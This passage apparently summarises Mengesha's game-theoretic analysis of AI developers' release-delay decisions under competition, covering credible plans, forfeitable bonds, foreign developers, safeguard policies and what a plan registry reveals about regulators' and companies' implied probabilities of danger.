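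In the example, credible plans could raise a company's estimate that its rival will delay from 20% to 90%. If the probability of danger is also 90%, the company's own delay then cuts the risk by 81 points, so it delays. Such plans don't change a minimax company's choice unless they are reliable enough to remove the rival's release from the list of states. Mengesha also suggests bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act on their own triggers. A bond worth just over 2 would persuade the company that expected its delay to cut the risk by 18 points, while a minimax company would need one worth more than 20.

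A national regulator faces the same problem with developers abroad. If they would release a dangerous system anyway, delay at home won't prevent the catastrophe and only adds to the loss. If delay at home would lead a less careful foreign developer to move faster, it could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. In the example, releasing is the best response to a rival's release, but the policy gives a rival that reads it no new reason to delay.

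The plans in a registry would reveal more about implied odds than a single decision does. A decision to delay gives only a lower limit on the regulator's probability of danger, while a plan to follow the 80% accurate safety test puts it between 1/21 and 4/9. But Mengesha would reward good plans with benefits such as lighter regulation and access to public computing resources, and a company might file a plan to get these benefits. To infer the company's odds, an observer would have to include them in the loss table.
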